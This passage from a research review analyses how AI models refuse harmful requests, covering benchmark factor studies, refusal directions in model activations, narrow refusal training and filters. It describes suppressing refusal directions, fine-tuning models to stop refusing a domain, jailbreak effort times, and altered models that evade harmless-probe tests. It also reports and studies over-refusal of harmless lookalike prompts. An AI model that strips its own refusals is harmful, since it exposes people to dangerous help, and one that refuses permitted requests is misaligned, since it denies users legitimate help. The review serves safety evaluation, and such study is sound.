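The full method includes a correction for each prompt in each language, which is large when the prompt gets more unsafe responses than expected. Among the 100 largest corrections, theft had the highest average of any category, at 4.0, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the problem cases cluster in physical harms. However, at least eight of the 18 theft entries are the same request about stealing a car in different languages, and the Bengali translation turned it into a question about warming a car up. Without those eight entries, the theft average falls to about 2.1, lower than in most other categories. The corrections also apply equally to every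 model, so they affect the average for theft but can't show that some models are unusually weak on it.

### More than one factor in HarmBench

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the tendency to refuse harmful requests is a single measurable attribute. It used public results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers. Three of the leaderboard's four relevant datasets were too easy to be informative, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%. The fourth, HarmBench, had 398 usable prompts and a pass rate of 67%. Two language models judged each response, and the study counted it as a pass only if both gave it a perfect score.

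The team fitted the formula with different numbers of factors to 80% of the responses, predicted the other 20%, and repeated this with five different splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the fit gave to what actually happened. Lower scores are better, since a probability of 90% scores 0.105 and a probability of 10% scores 2.303. The table converts each log-loss back into a typical probability. Its first row is a baseline calculated from the overall pass rate.

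| Prediction method | Factors | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a 67% chance of passing every time | 0 | 0.634 | 53% |
| Best one-factor fit | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Factors by type of request | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| Factors by harm domain | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The three types of request are direct requests (199 prompts), requests with a longer context (99) and requests to reproduce copyrighted text (100). The fit with these three factors beat the best one-factor fit in all five splits, by 0.060 to 0.067, so the extra factors capture more than noise. But the one-factor fit achieves about 83% of the improvement from the first row of the table to the three-factor result. Some of that improvement comes from knowing how hard each prompt is, which doesn't depend on any general tendency among the models.

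The paper's log-loss of 0.470 for the standard one-factor formula makes the case against a single factor look stronger than it is. A simpler version, in which every prompt has the same discrimination, did better, at 0.330. The simpler version is a special case of the standard one, so the standard one should match the responses used for fitting at least as well. It matched even those responses worse, which suggests that the software found poor parameter values. Stewart and colleagues rightly base their main comparison on the 0.322 in the table, which comes from a version that also allows each prompt a minimum chance of a safe response. Multiple factors also helped when every prompt had the same discrimination, lowering the log-loss from 0.330 to 0.263.

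It is less clear that the extra factors correspond to kinds of harm. Sorting prompts into seven harm domains scored only 0.003 higher at predicting the responses than sorting them by type of request, while each fit's scores varied between splits with a standard deviation of 0.006. Both ways of sorting also give copyright its own factor, and copyright is less correlated with the other six domains (0.34 to 0.64) than they are with each other (mostly 0.65 to 0.85).

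Stewart and colleagues convincingly explain the difference. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics can't recite them, even if it doesn't refuse the request. The separate copyright factor is therefore poor evidence that models have separate weaknesses on fraud and weapons.

To check whether copyright explained the whole result, the team removed it and compared one factor with two, one for direct requests and one for requests with a longer context. Two factors still did better in every split, with an average log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. This means the typical probability given to the actual outcome rose from about 75% to 76%. This small gain comes from separating prompts by form. Comparing one factor with six harm domains, again without copyright, would test for separate weaknesses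 more directly, but the team ran the follow-up only for the two types of request.

### Developer differences that remain

The same study also looked for separate weaknesses by comparing 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. If a single tendency explains the results, two equally strong models should be equally likely to pass any given prompt, whoever built them. Stewart and colleagues found that 13 of the 398 prompts failed this check when they matched models on overall strength, but only one did when they matched them on strength within each type of request.

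A score that combines several types of prompt can produce this pattern. Suppose one developer's models are better at refusing copyright requests and another's are better at refusing requests with a longer context. A model from each developer could then have the same total score but differ on many individual prompts, even though none of those prompts is unusual. Matching the models by their score on each type removes the differences.

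Matching models within harm domains also removed most of the differences between developers, but some remained in cybercrime. The two developers' models still differed on two of the 67 cybercrime prompts. With a second statistical method, they differed on four, plus one misinformation prompt. Models that are equally strong on cybercrime overall can apparently still differ on particular kinds of request. One possible reason is that the two companies disagree about where legitimate security work ends.

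This is suggestive evidence at most. The team set its threshold so that each domain had a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across the seven domains is about 30%. Both methods flagged cybercrime, which strengthens the evidence.

The lack of flags elsewhere doesn't show that the developers' models are alike either. If one company's models were better on every chemical and biological prompt, they would get a higher strength in that domain, and the check would compare them with equally strong models from the other company. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Models from one company also share much of their training, so 21 and 11 models provide less evidence than the same numbers of unrelated ones.

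### How both results can be true

The correlations that Stewart and colleagues found would easily pass the test that Zhang and colleagues used. Suppose the six domains other than copyright all have correlations of 0.75 with each other and 0.5 with copyright, near the middle of the reported ranges. The first eigenvalue is then about 5.1 and the second about 0.64, a ratio of 8. The closeness to Zhang and colleagues' ratio of 7.37 is a coincidence, because they calculated theirs from responses to individual prompts, which are noisier than estimates for whole domains. But the example shows that one set of results can support both conclusions. The eigenvalue ratio is high when one factor is much larger than the next, and the smaller factors can still be real and improve predictions.

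A tester who wants to predict one category from another needs to know how much variation the shared factor leaves unexplained. The square of the correlation between two categories is the share of the variation in one that a linear prediction from the other explains. The last column of this table assumes that the results are normally distributed.

| Correlation | Variation explained | Variation unexplained | Typical error, compared with always guessing the average | Chance that the weaker of two models on one category is also weaker on the other |
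|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 12% | 88% | 94% | 61% |
| 0.65 | 42% | 58% | 76% | 73% |
| 0.85 | 72% | 28% | 53% | 82% |

Suppose that unsafe rates average 20% for both fraud and weapons, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that a new model has a rate of 40% on fraud. If the correlation is 0.85, the best prediction for weapons is 37%, and the true figure will be between 27% and 47% about 95% of the time. If the correlation is 0.65, the prediction is 33% and the range is 18% to 48%. In the second case, the tester can guess that the model is worse than average on weapons but can't rule out that it is average. Real predictions would be less accurate, because the correlations in the study are between estimated strengths, and unsafe rates from small sets of prompts have extra noise.

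The two studies also differ in ways that could affect how many factors they find:

- **Prompts.** HarmBench includes 100 copyright requests and MultiJail has no copyright category.
- **Models.** Zhang and colleagues tested 16 commercial base models. Stewart and colleagues had 81 models from many developers, including some older open ones. A larger and more varied set makes small factors easier to detect.
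- **Scoring.** Zhang and colleagues accepted partial refusals as safe, but Stewart and colleagues failed any response that either judge marked below perfect. The stricter rule counts small differences in how models answer that the looser one ignores.

A single factor explains even less of the variation between models when the tests are broader. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found that one factor explained 47% of the variation across eight benchmarks and three factors explained 77%. However, their benchmarks also covered truthfulness and the refusal of harmless requests.

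A model's resistance to attack can also vary widely within a category. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) tested 14 models with almost 44,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at 16 minority groups, and found that a single model's resistance rate varied by up to 42% depending on the group. One θ per model can still describe these results if every model protects the same groups best, because prompts about the other groups are then harder to resist. The results would conflict with a general tendency only if different models protected different groups.

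Both factor studies also mainly used requests with no added jailbreak attack, apart from the translation in MultiJail, so their results are closer to baseline unsafe rates than to attack success rates. Attacks changed the order of the categories considerably in the MLCommons benchmark, and they might also change how strongly the categories correlate across models. An attack that weakened refusal in general would probably strengthen the shared factor, but one that worked only on some subjects could weaken it.

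A correlation between models also cannot establish that refusal has a shared mechanism inside each of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it has one, citing experiments suggesting that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, but differences in how much developers invest in safety could also explain their data. Developers that invest more may train their models more thoroughly on every category, and the categories would then be correlated across models even if each had its own mechanism. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to change how a model refuses one kind of request and see whether its refusals of other kinds change as well.

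## Why refusal spreads across categories and when it does not

Experiments suggest that language models use much of the same internal mechanism to refuse different kinds of harmful requests. The overlap seems greater in the step that produces a refusal than in the step that recognises a request as harmful. These experiments require access to a model's internal activity, so nearly all of the evidence comes from open models, most of them small.

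### Directions in a model's internal activity

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of thousands of numbers for every word or piece of a word. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space is a way of changing all the numbers together in fixed proportions. To find one that goes with harmful requests, they can run the model on two sets of prompts and subtract the averages:

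direction = average activity on harmful prompts − average activity on harmless prompts

They can then strengthen or suppress the activity along that direction and see whether the model's responses change. This tests what causes a refusal.

The best-known result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), whose paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found one such direction in each. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests, but far fewer when the team suppressed the direction. When the team strengthened it, the models also refused harmless requests. For example, one declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

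Arditi and colleagues pooled harmful requests from several collections and didn't compare results across harm categories. An intervention that removes most refusals on a mixed set of requests must affect the larger categories, but it could leave a small category almost unaffected without changing the average much.

### More than one direction

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found groups of refusal directions spanning up to five dimensions. They also found sets of directions in which suppressing one barely changed the activity along the others. In one small Gemma model, suppressing four or more of these together weakened refusal more than suppressing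 the original single direction.

A model can therefore have several partly independent routes to a refusal, but they need not be specific to categories such as fraud or weapons. Wollschläger and colleagues also pooled their harmful prompts. If a model had five routes and each handled every category, it would still have a general tendency to comply or refuse.

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) links the extra directions to the form of a prompt. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and examined how its internal activity changed. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse, while smaller directions responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. This fits Stewart and colleagues' finding that separating prompts by form improves predictions, but Pan and colleagues didn't compare harm categories either.

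Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 types of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. These included refusals of hate speech, help with crime and unqualified professional advice, as well as of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. They measured how similar the directions for these types were by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the team concluded that different types of refusal have distinct directions.

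These cosines are hard to interpret because the team subtracted the same harmless average to get ten of the 11 directions. Suppose the averages for hate speech, crime and harmless prompts are all equally far apart. They form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the harmless average to the other two are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5. Two topics with no special connection could therefore produce the same cosine as two that share part of a refusal mechanism.

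Joad and colleagues built a test set on which each model initially refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. Strengthening either the hate speech direction or the crime direction raised both refusal rates to at least 97% in all three models they tested. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. For example, directions derived from requests that treated the model as a person produced replies stressing that it wasn't human.

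Suppressing the directions gave less clear results. The hate speech direction accounted for 0.4% to 19% of refusals in a mixed test, depending on the model, and the crime direction for 14% to 48%. A direction computed from all 11 types accounted for 70% to 87%, which suggests a large shared component that any single type captures poorly. However, the paper reports that suppressing its main safety direction made safety refusals collapse, which is hard to reconcile with the 2% to 14% that direction accounted for in the mixed test.

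### Recognising harm and refusing it

A model could use the same refusal mechanism across categories but still recognise some kinds of harm better than others. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for this separation between recognising harm and refusing by comparing internal activity at two points in the input. At the last word of the request, the activity for harmful requests that the model had accepted resembled the activity for other harmful requests. At the end of the input, after formatting that the software adds, it resembled the activity for other accepted requests.

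Zhao and colleagues report that the directions for harm and refusal in Llama 2 were almost at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar cosine, 0.16, for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the harm and refusal directions do different things by asking models whether harmless requests, such as one for help making a cake, could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Strengthening the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The first result is good evidence that the harm direction affects how a model classifies a request. The second is weaker evidence, because a direction that makes a model produce refusal words might also make "No" more likely whatever the question.

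The most relevant finding for harm categories is that harm directions may vary from one category to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. A jailbreak that stops a model from recognising a request as harmful might therefore work for some categories and fail for others, while one that interferes with refusal itself should work more widely. Zhao and colleagues found jailbreaks of the second kind, which weakened the internal signal for refusal while the signal for harm stayed strong.

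Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, examined the differences between categories directly. They used 11 harm categories, each with 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on closely matched topics, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a harm direction v for each category and a general harm direction from a mixture of all of them. Then they removed the shared part from each category's direction:

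remainder = v − (v · g) g

where g is the general direction scaled to length 1, and v · g measures how far v extends along it. In a space with only two dimensions, suppose that g is (1, 0), the fraud direction is (3, 1) and the hate direction is (3, −1). The fraud and hate directions have a cosine of 0.8, so they look alike. But their remainders, (0, 1) and (0, −1), point in opposite directions.

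Adding some of the remainders to the activity on harmless prompts affected refusal, which suggests that these remainders carry more than information about the topic and that the general direction does not contain everything that matters for safety. The remainders for adult content and for hate, harassment and violence were the most likely to make models classify harmless requests as harmful. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects, and the other five had little or none. The order of the categories was similar in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97.

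The effect on refusal depended more on the model, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the remainder for hate raised the share of harmless requests classified as harmful by 61 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised that share by only 5 points but made the model refuse 7%.

This is the clearest internal evidence that categories can affect refusal in ways a general harm direction doesn't capture. The experiment can't show how large the effect normally is, because Park, Jeong and colleagues scaled all the remainders to the same length within each model before adding them. In the two-dimensional example, the fraud remainder is only a third as long as the shared part, and many real remainders could be even smaller. The remainders also tended to increase activity along the general harm direction in later layers,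 so some of their effect may pass through the shared mechanism.

Detecting a category inside a model is much weaker evidence that refusal depends on it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) identified ten harm categories from the same internal state that supplied its refusal score, with AUCs of 0.89 to 0.97. But the average AUC was already 0.90 in the model's first block, before most of its processing. Words such as "malware" identify a category even if the model doesn't use that category when it refuses.

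### Training refusal on one topic

If categories share a refusal mechanism, training a model to refuse one topic should also affect how it responds to others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) give an example. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics, so they trained it on about 40,000 political prompts paired with refusals. They tested it on political manipulation, three broad sets of harmful prompts, and XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that look harmful.

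| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of political manipulation | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Unsafe responses on the three broad sets | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Refusal of harmless lookalike prompts | 2% | 74% |

Refusal training on politics almost eliminated unsafe responses on other subjects. But the model also refused about three quarters of the harmless lookalike prompts, so it may have learned to refuse anything that sounded suspicious. López-Ávila and colleagues accept that they can't separate the safety gain from this rise in over-refusal. They also report the unsafe rate only as an average over the three sets, so it is unclear whether refusal spread equally to every kind of harm.

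Harmless examples in the training data made a large difference. In another comparison, the team trained the model on both refusals and ordinary helpful answers. Replacing answers from an outside source with checked answers from the model itself cut refusal of the lookalike prompts from 15.2% to 5.2%. The paper describes the accompanying rise in unsafe responses as modest, so some of the protection on other subjects seems to survive without widespread over-refusal.

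The team also trained the model on harmless political requests that resembled harmful ones. On new pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, refusal of the harmless ones fell from 33% to 4%, while refusal of the harmful ones fell only from 92% to 88%. Developers can evidently teach a model a fairly precise boundary within one topic, and how far refusal spreads depends partly on the examples they choose. López-Ávila and colleagues tested only political persuasion, mostly on one model. Training a model to refuse a harmless topic, such as cooking, would help show whether the spread is related to harm.

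### Weakening refusal on one topic

Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested the reverse. They trained Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B to stop refusing requests in one domain, either cybersecurity or a broad domain labelled "safety", and measured refusal in seven domains. The table shows refusal rates for five of the seven.

| Domain tested | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity weakened | Mistral, safety weakened | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity weakened | Qwen, safety weakened |
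|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67% | 6% | 10% | 93% | 10% | 13% |
| Safety | 94% | 64% | 36.6% | 98% | 91% | 18.3% |
| Bias | 96.5% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 100% | 94.5% | 62% |
| Toxicity | 100% | 99% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 71% |
| Privacy | 28% | 28% | 9.5% | 32% | 32% | 25% |

Weakening refusal on cybersecurity spread mainly to safety in Mistral and had little effect on most domains in Qwen. Weakening refusal on safety spread much further. Part of the reason may be that the safety prompts came from several general benchmarks and probably covered many kinds of harm.

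Mushtaq and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Mistral before any retraining. Its internal direction for cybersecurity was most similar to its activity on safety prompts, and its direction for safety overlapped with every other domain. This suggests that internal similarity may predict how far a change will spread, but two interventions are too few to establish that.

The spread isn't inevitable either. In a further experiment on the safety domain, the team added refusals from the other domains to the training data. Mistral then refused 69.5% of cybersecurity requests, compared with 10% without those examples, while its refusal rate on safety stayed low at 41%. Refusals on bias recovered only partly, to 56.5%. Two categories can therefore share a mechanism in the original model and still have very different refusal rates after further training.

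### Filters for chosen categories

Developers can also protect a category without changing how the model itself refuses, by adding a classifier. This separate model blocks requests or responses that it identifies as belonging to a forbidden category, such as help with biological weapons. A classifier trained only on biology gives no direct protection against fraud.

Official tests found that by late 2025, protection differed widely across models and harm categories. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute's testers found jailbreaks that worked across a range of harmful requests in every system they examined. However, the expert time needed to find them was increasing for some models and categories. For biological misuse, it rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

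*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. If both times come from the same system, its protection against biological misuse took 30 times as long to defeat. Davies attributes improvements in resistance to engineering effort, since a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The times reflect filters, refusal training and any other safeguards together, so they can't show how much a filter contributed. They also can't be converted into attack success rates, because a jailbreak that takes hours to find may then work on many requests.

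Suppose attacks on a model succeed for 40% of fraud requests and 20% of weapons requests, and other models have the same two-to-one ratio. The developer then adds a filter that stops 95% of the harmful weapons responses. The weapons rate falls to 1% while the fraud rate stays at 40%, so a prediction based on the other models' ratio would still put the weapons rate at 20%.

A tester who measures only fraud will predict a weapons rate of 20%, which is far too high. Measuring only weapons and applying the usual ratio is more dangerous, because the tester will predict a fraud rate of 2% when the true rate is 40%.

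Filters can also hide a strong relationship between categories. Suppose that, without filters, every model's weapons rate is half its fraud rate, so the correlation is 1. Suppose also that fraud rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If half the models, chosen regardless of their fraud rates, get this filter, the correlation across all the models drops to about 0.26. The correlation within each half is still 1, so a tester who knows which models have the filter can predict as well as before.

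The filter would let the answers to most harmless prompts through unchanged, so a method that predicts attack success rates from harmless prompts would give the same estimate with or without the filter. Harmless questions about the protected subject might trigger false alarms, which would show that a filter exists but not how well it withstands an attack.

Testers could instead estimate the model's own weapons rate and multiply it by the share of harmful responses that the filter misses, here 20% × 5% = 1%. This works only if the filter catches the same share of the harmful responses that attacks produce. If a disguise that fools the model also makes the filter miss 25% of harmful responses, the true rate will be 5%. Testers would have to attack the whole system, including the filter, to find that out.

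### Models with weakened refusals

People with access to an open model's parameters can weaken its refusals while leaving its ordinary answers almost unchanged. When Arditi and colleagues compared original and altered versions of five models on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics, no score changed by more than 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. A tester with both versions might notice this drop, but the altered version's score alone would look normal, because the original models differed from each other by almost 15 points on that test.

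This is a serious problem for predictions from harmless prompts. Suppose the original model is one of the reference models and has an attack success rate of 20%. If the altered version answers the harmless probes in nearly the same way, its predicted rate will also be about 20%, even if its true rate is 80%. More probes of the same kind won't help, because the two models will answer those similarly too.

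Results in one category may still predict results in another if the alteration weakened refusal in general. A few harmful requests about fraud would then reveal the problem, and the tester could reasonably suspect every other category. After a narrow alteration, such predictions can fail. When Mushtaq and colleagues weakened Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity, the model still refused 99% of toxicity requests and 94.5% of bias requests, but only 6% of cybersecurity requests. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.3 points, though the team had chosen versions whose scores on part of that test stayed close to the original.

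Harmless prompts that look harmful might detect some of these changes, since they are more likely to provoke a refusal. Mushtaq and colleagues found mixed results. When they weakened Qwen's refusals on safety, its refusal rate on XSTest fell from 51.5% to 10.5%. When they weakened Mistral's refusals on cybersecurity, its rate rose slightly, from 42% to 44.5%. Both original rates are surprisingly high for harmless prompts, given the 2% that López-Ávila and colleagues reported for Qwen3-8B. XSTest also includes harmful prompts for comparison, and if Mushtaq and colleagues counted those, Qwen's rate may have fallen partly because it refused fewer of them.

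Checking whether a model recognises harm may not show whether it will refuse harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that retraining models to accept such requests had little effect on their internal signals for harm. A retrained model might therefore correctly classify a request as harmful and still answer it.

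## Refusal of harmless requests that look harmful

Models that refuse many harmless prompts because they look harmful also tend to refuse more of the harmful ones. The link is too weak for testers to use harmless prompts alone to measure how readily a model refuses dangerous requests. In the largest comparison so far, it accounts for only about half of the differences between models. Contrary to this pattern, some recent training methods make a model refuse fewer harmless requests and also give fewer harmful answers.

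### How researchers build lookalike prompts

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request. Ordinary questions rarely provoke it, so researchers test for it with lookalike prompts, which resemble harmful requests in wording or form. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of these, all written by hand. One asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Others use figures of speech, refer to violence in video games or ask for private details about fictional characters.

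A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these prompts, so the team also wrote 200 harmful counterparts, changing as few words as possible. An early Mistral model refused almost none of the harmless prompts but complied with even the most unsafe prompts. Llama 2, with the instructions Meta originally supplied, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright and another 22% in part. GPT-4 did well on both sets. It refused all but one of the harmful prompts and refused outright only 6% of the harmless ones.

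*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the process. A language model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests in ten categories, then rewrote each one into five versions meant to be harmless but still likely to provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether each version was safe, and the team kept about 80,000. A harder set, OR-Bench-Hard, has about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models refused.

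Choosing prompts that models refuse can also raise the share of harmful prompts mislabelled as harmless. The team calculates that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote may be harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be as many as 1,440 prompts, more than the whole of OR-Bench-Hard. Models are more likely to refuse these prompts, so they could make up far more than 1.8% of the hard set. Any that remain there would exaggerate the link between refusing harmless lookalikes and refusing harmful requests.

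### Strictness and discernment

One way to picture refusal is as a suspicion score with a threshold. The more harmful a request appears, the higher its score, and the model refuses anything above the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more requests, both harmful ones and harmless ones that look harmful. Models can also differ in discernment, meaning how far apart they score these two kinds of request.

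In this invented example, lookalikes score 0 on average, and the scores for both kinds of request are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Model | Average score of harmful requests | Threshold | Lookalikes refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2 | 2 | 2% | 50% |
| Moderate | 2 | 1 | 16% | 84% |
| Strict | 2 | 0 | 50% | 98% |
| Discerning | 4 | 2 | 2% | 98% |

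A tester cannot work out how often a model refuses harmful requests from the lookalikes alone, because the discerning model refuses as few lookalikes as the lenient model but almost twice as many harmful requests. The lookalikes would be enough if all models were like the first three.

Changing the strictness of a single model usually moves its refusal rates for harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes in the same direction. When Cui and colleagues added an instruction to be safe as well as helpful, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more harmful prompts and 55% more lookalikes. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20% and 10%, so the over-refusal that comes with added strictness varies a lot between models.

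*OPIUM* (2026) reports the same effect from changing a model's internal activity. Strengthening a refusal direction in Qwen 2.5 7B cut its rate of compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also cut its rate of full answers to harmless requests that look harmful from 56.3% to 38.4%.

### How strong the link is across models

Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing the harmless lookalikes in OR-Bench-Hard. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a similar correlation, 0.84, with newly generated prompts. However, over-refusal results depend on which lookalikes are used. Those in *SSP-Bench* agreed fairly well with those from OR-Bench (0.78) but correlated weakly and negatively with those from XSTest. XSTest may measure a different aspect of over-refusal, and Cui and colleagues consider it too easy for newer models.

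Fonseca Rivera and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They collected one response per prompt from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and scored each benchmark with its own judge. They then used item response theory to estimate each model's strength on each benchmark. Their factor analysis used the 134 models that had a valid score for every prompt.

Adding a second factor raises the share of variance explained from 47% to 69%, and a third raises it to 77%. The team settled on three:

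| Factor | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The statistical criteria disagreed about whether to keep two factors or three, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude only that there are at least two.

Models' scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with scores on OR-Bench-Hard, where a higher score means answering more harmless requests that look harmful. Models that answer more of these requests therefore tend to refuse fewer harmful ones.

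Squaring these correlations shows that lookalikes and harmful requests share 45% to 59% of their variance, while the two harmful collections share 79%. A model's treatment of lookalikes therefore helps predict how it treats harmful requests, but a second harmful benchmark predicts this much better.

### What a lookalike score says about one model

If the results are normally distributed, correlations of this size mean that in about 73% to 78% of pairs of models, the model that refuses more harmless lookalikes is also stricter on harmful requests.

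Predictions for a single model are rough. Suppose unsafe rates average 40%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the correlation is 0.72. A model that is one standard deviation stricter than average on lookalikes has a predicted unsafe rate of 29%, but its true rate could be anywhere from 9% to 50%. There is about a 15% chance that the model is less safe than average.

Even this prediction requires unsafe rates that testers have already measured by giving harmful prompts to other models. Without those rates, a tester can call a model strict or lenient but can't convert its lookalike score into an unsafe rate. Predicting an attack success rate is harder still, because HarmBench and SORRY-Bench mainly measure responses to requests with no jailbreak applied.

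Refusal rates on lookalikes are also an uncertain guide to how well a model handles each category of harm. In Cui and colleagues' results, the two measures agree on sexual content: Mistral Large refused none of the lookalikes, and the Mistral models complied with more than half of the harmful requests. But *SSP-Bench* found the most over-refusal on hate and discrimination (16.3%, compared with 3.3% on illegal activities), while hate was among the categories with the most unsafe responses to plain requests in the MLCommons benchmark. These two tests used different models and prompts, but they show that frequent refusal of harmless requests on a subject doesn't guarantee safe responses to harmful ones.

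### Why AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer fall on other factors

AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer do not group with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, though all four are collections of harmful requests and a single refusal tendency should group them together. The reasons probably have little to do with kinds of harm.

AdvBench and Health-ORSC, a set of health prompts, share a factor and are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching for fixed phrases. A model that declines in unusual words could do badly on both, even if it gives no harmful help. The factor may therefore partly reflect how models phrase their refusals. In Cui and colleagues' study, AdvBench ranked models almost exactly as another set of harmful prompts did (0.991), which also suggests that its requests aren't unusual. Rescoring AdvBench with a language model would test whether phrasing explains the shared factor.

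A model can respond safely to Do-Not-Answer prompts without refusing. *Risk and Response in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the benchmark's 939 prompts, of which only 243 concern malicious use. Others concern matters such as mental health and emotional dependence on a chatbot. The benchmark sorts responses into six types, including correcting the user's opinion, presenting both sides and answering cautiously with a disclaimer. Correcting a false claim is close to what TruthfulQA tests, and the truthfulness factor has almost no correlation with refusal strictness (0.01).

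So the 47% figure is weak evidence against a general tendency to comply or refuse. The benchmarks separate by how a model can give a safe answer, and perhaps by how the judge works, whereas distinct weaknesses on fraud and weapons would appear as differences between harm categories within a benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't compare harm categories in this analysis, so they can't rule those weaknesses out, but their results show that refusal strictness is only one part of safety.

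### Studies that find no overall link

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models, and concluded that the two are effectively independent. But the result depends heavily on Airavata, an Indian model that refused 41% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts and still complied with 12% of the harmful requests. No other model refused more than about 11% of the harmless prompts. Without Airavata, the published rates give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to comply with fewer harmful requests.

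Disagreement between judges may hide more of the link. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judge models, whose rates had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. If the lower figure reflects how reliable the measurement is, even a perfect link would appear as a correlation of only about 0.6. Lookalikes also have a practical advantage here, because judges agree much more closely on whether a model refused than on whether its answer was harmful.

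Some of the exceptions are too large to be explained by judge error. Qwen 2.5 7B and a DeepSeek model of the same size both refused less than 1% of the harmless lookalikes, but the Qwen model complied with 0.16% of the harmful requests and the DeepSeek model with 30%. The two models are close to the discerning and lenient models, respectively, in the invented example.

In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) had 72 models control a simulated hospital robot. They gave each model 270 harmful instructions and 270 harmless rewrites with nearly the same structure. Across all models, the rank correlation between harmful responses and over-refusal was only −0.10, which could easily be due to chance. But it was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models.

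One would expect this if models from the same developer differ mainly in strictness, while models from different developers also differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Seven models per family is a small sample, and Nakao and Takemoto looked at these two families only after noticing the pattern. If the pattern holds, a lookalike test would be more useful for comparing versions of one developer's model than for comparing developers.

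The test failed badly in one case from the same study. Adding a reminder to behave responsibly raised over-refusal in MedGemma 4B, a small medical model from Google, from 7% to 96%. Yet its responses to at least 72% of the harmful instructions still broke a principle of medical ethics. The judge counted any such breach, so some of these responses may not have simply complied with the instructions.

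### Training that reduces both problems

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Alignment Waltz* that a developer can reduce over-refusal without accepting more harmful answers. They started with Llama 3.1 8B and rewarded only responses that were safe and didn't refuse a harmless request. They trained a single model in one version and two copies together in another, with one copy answering and the other suggesting corrections.

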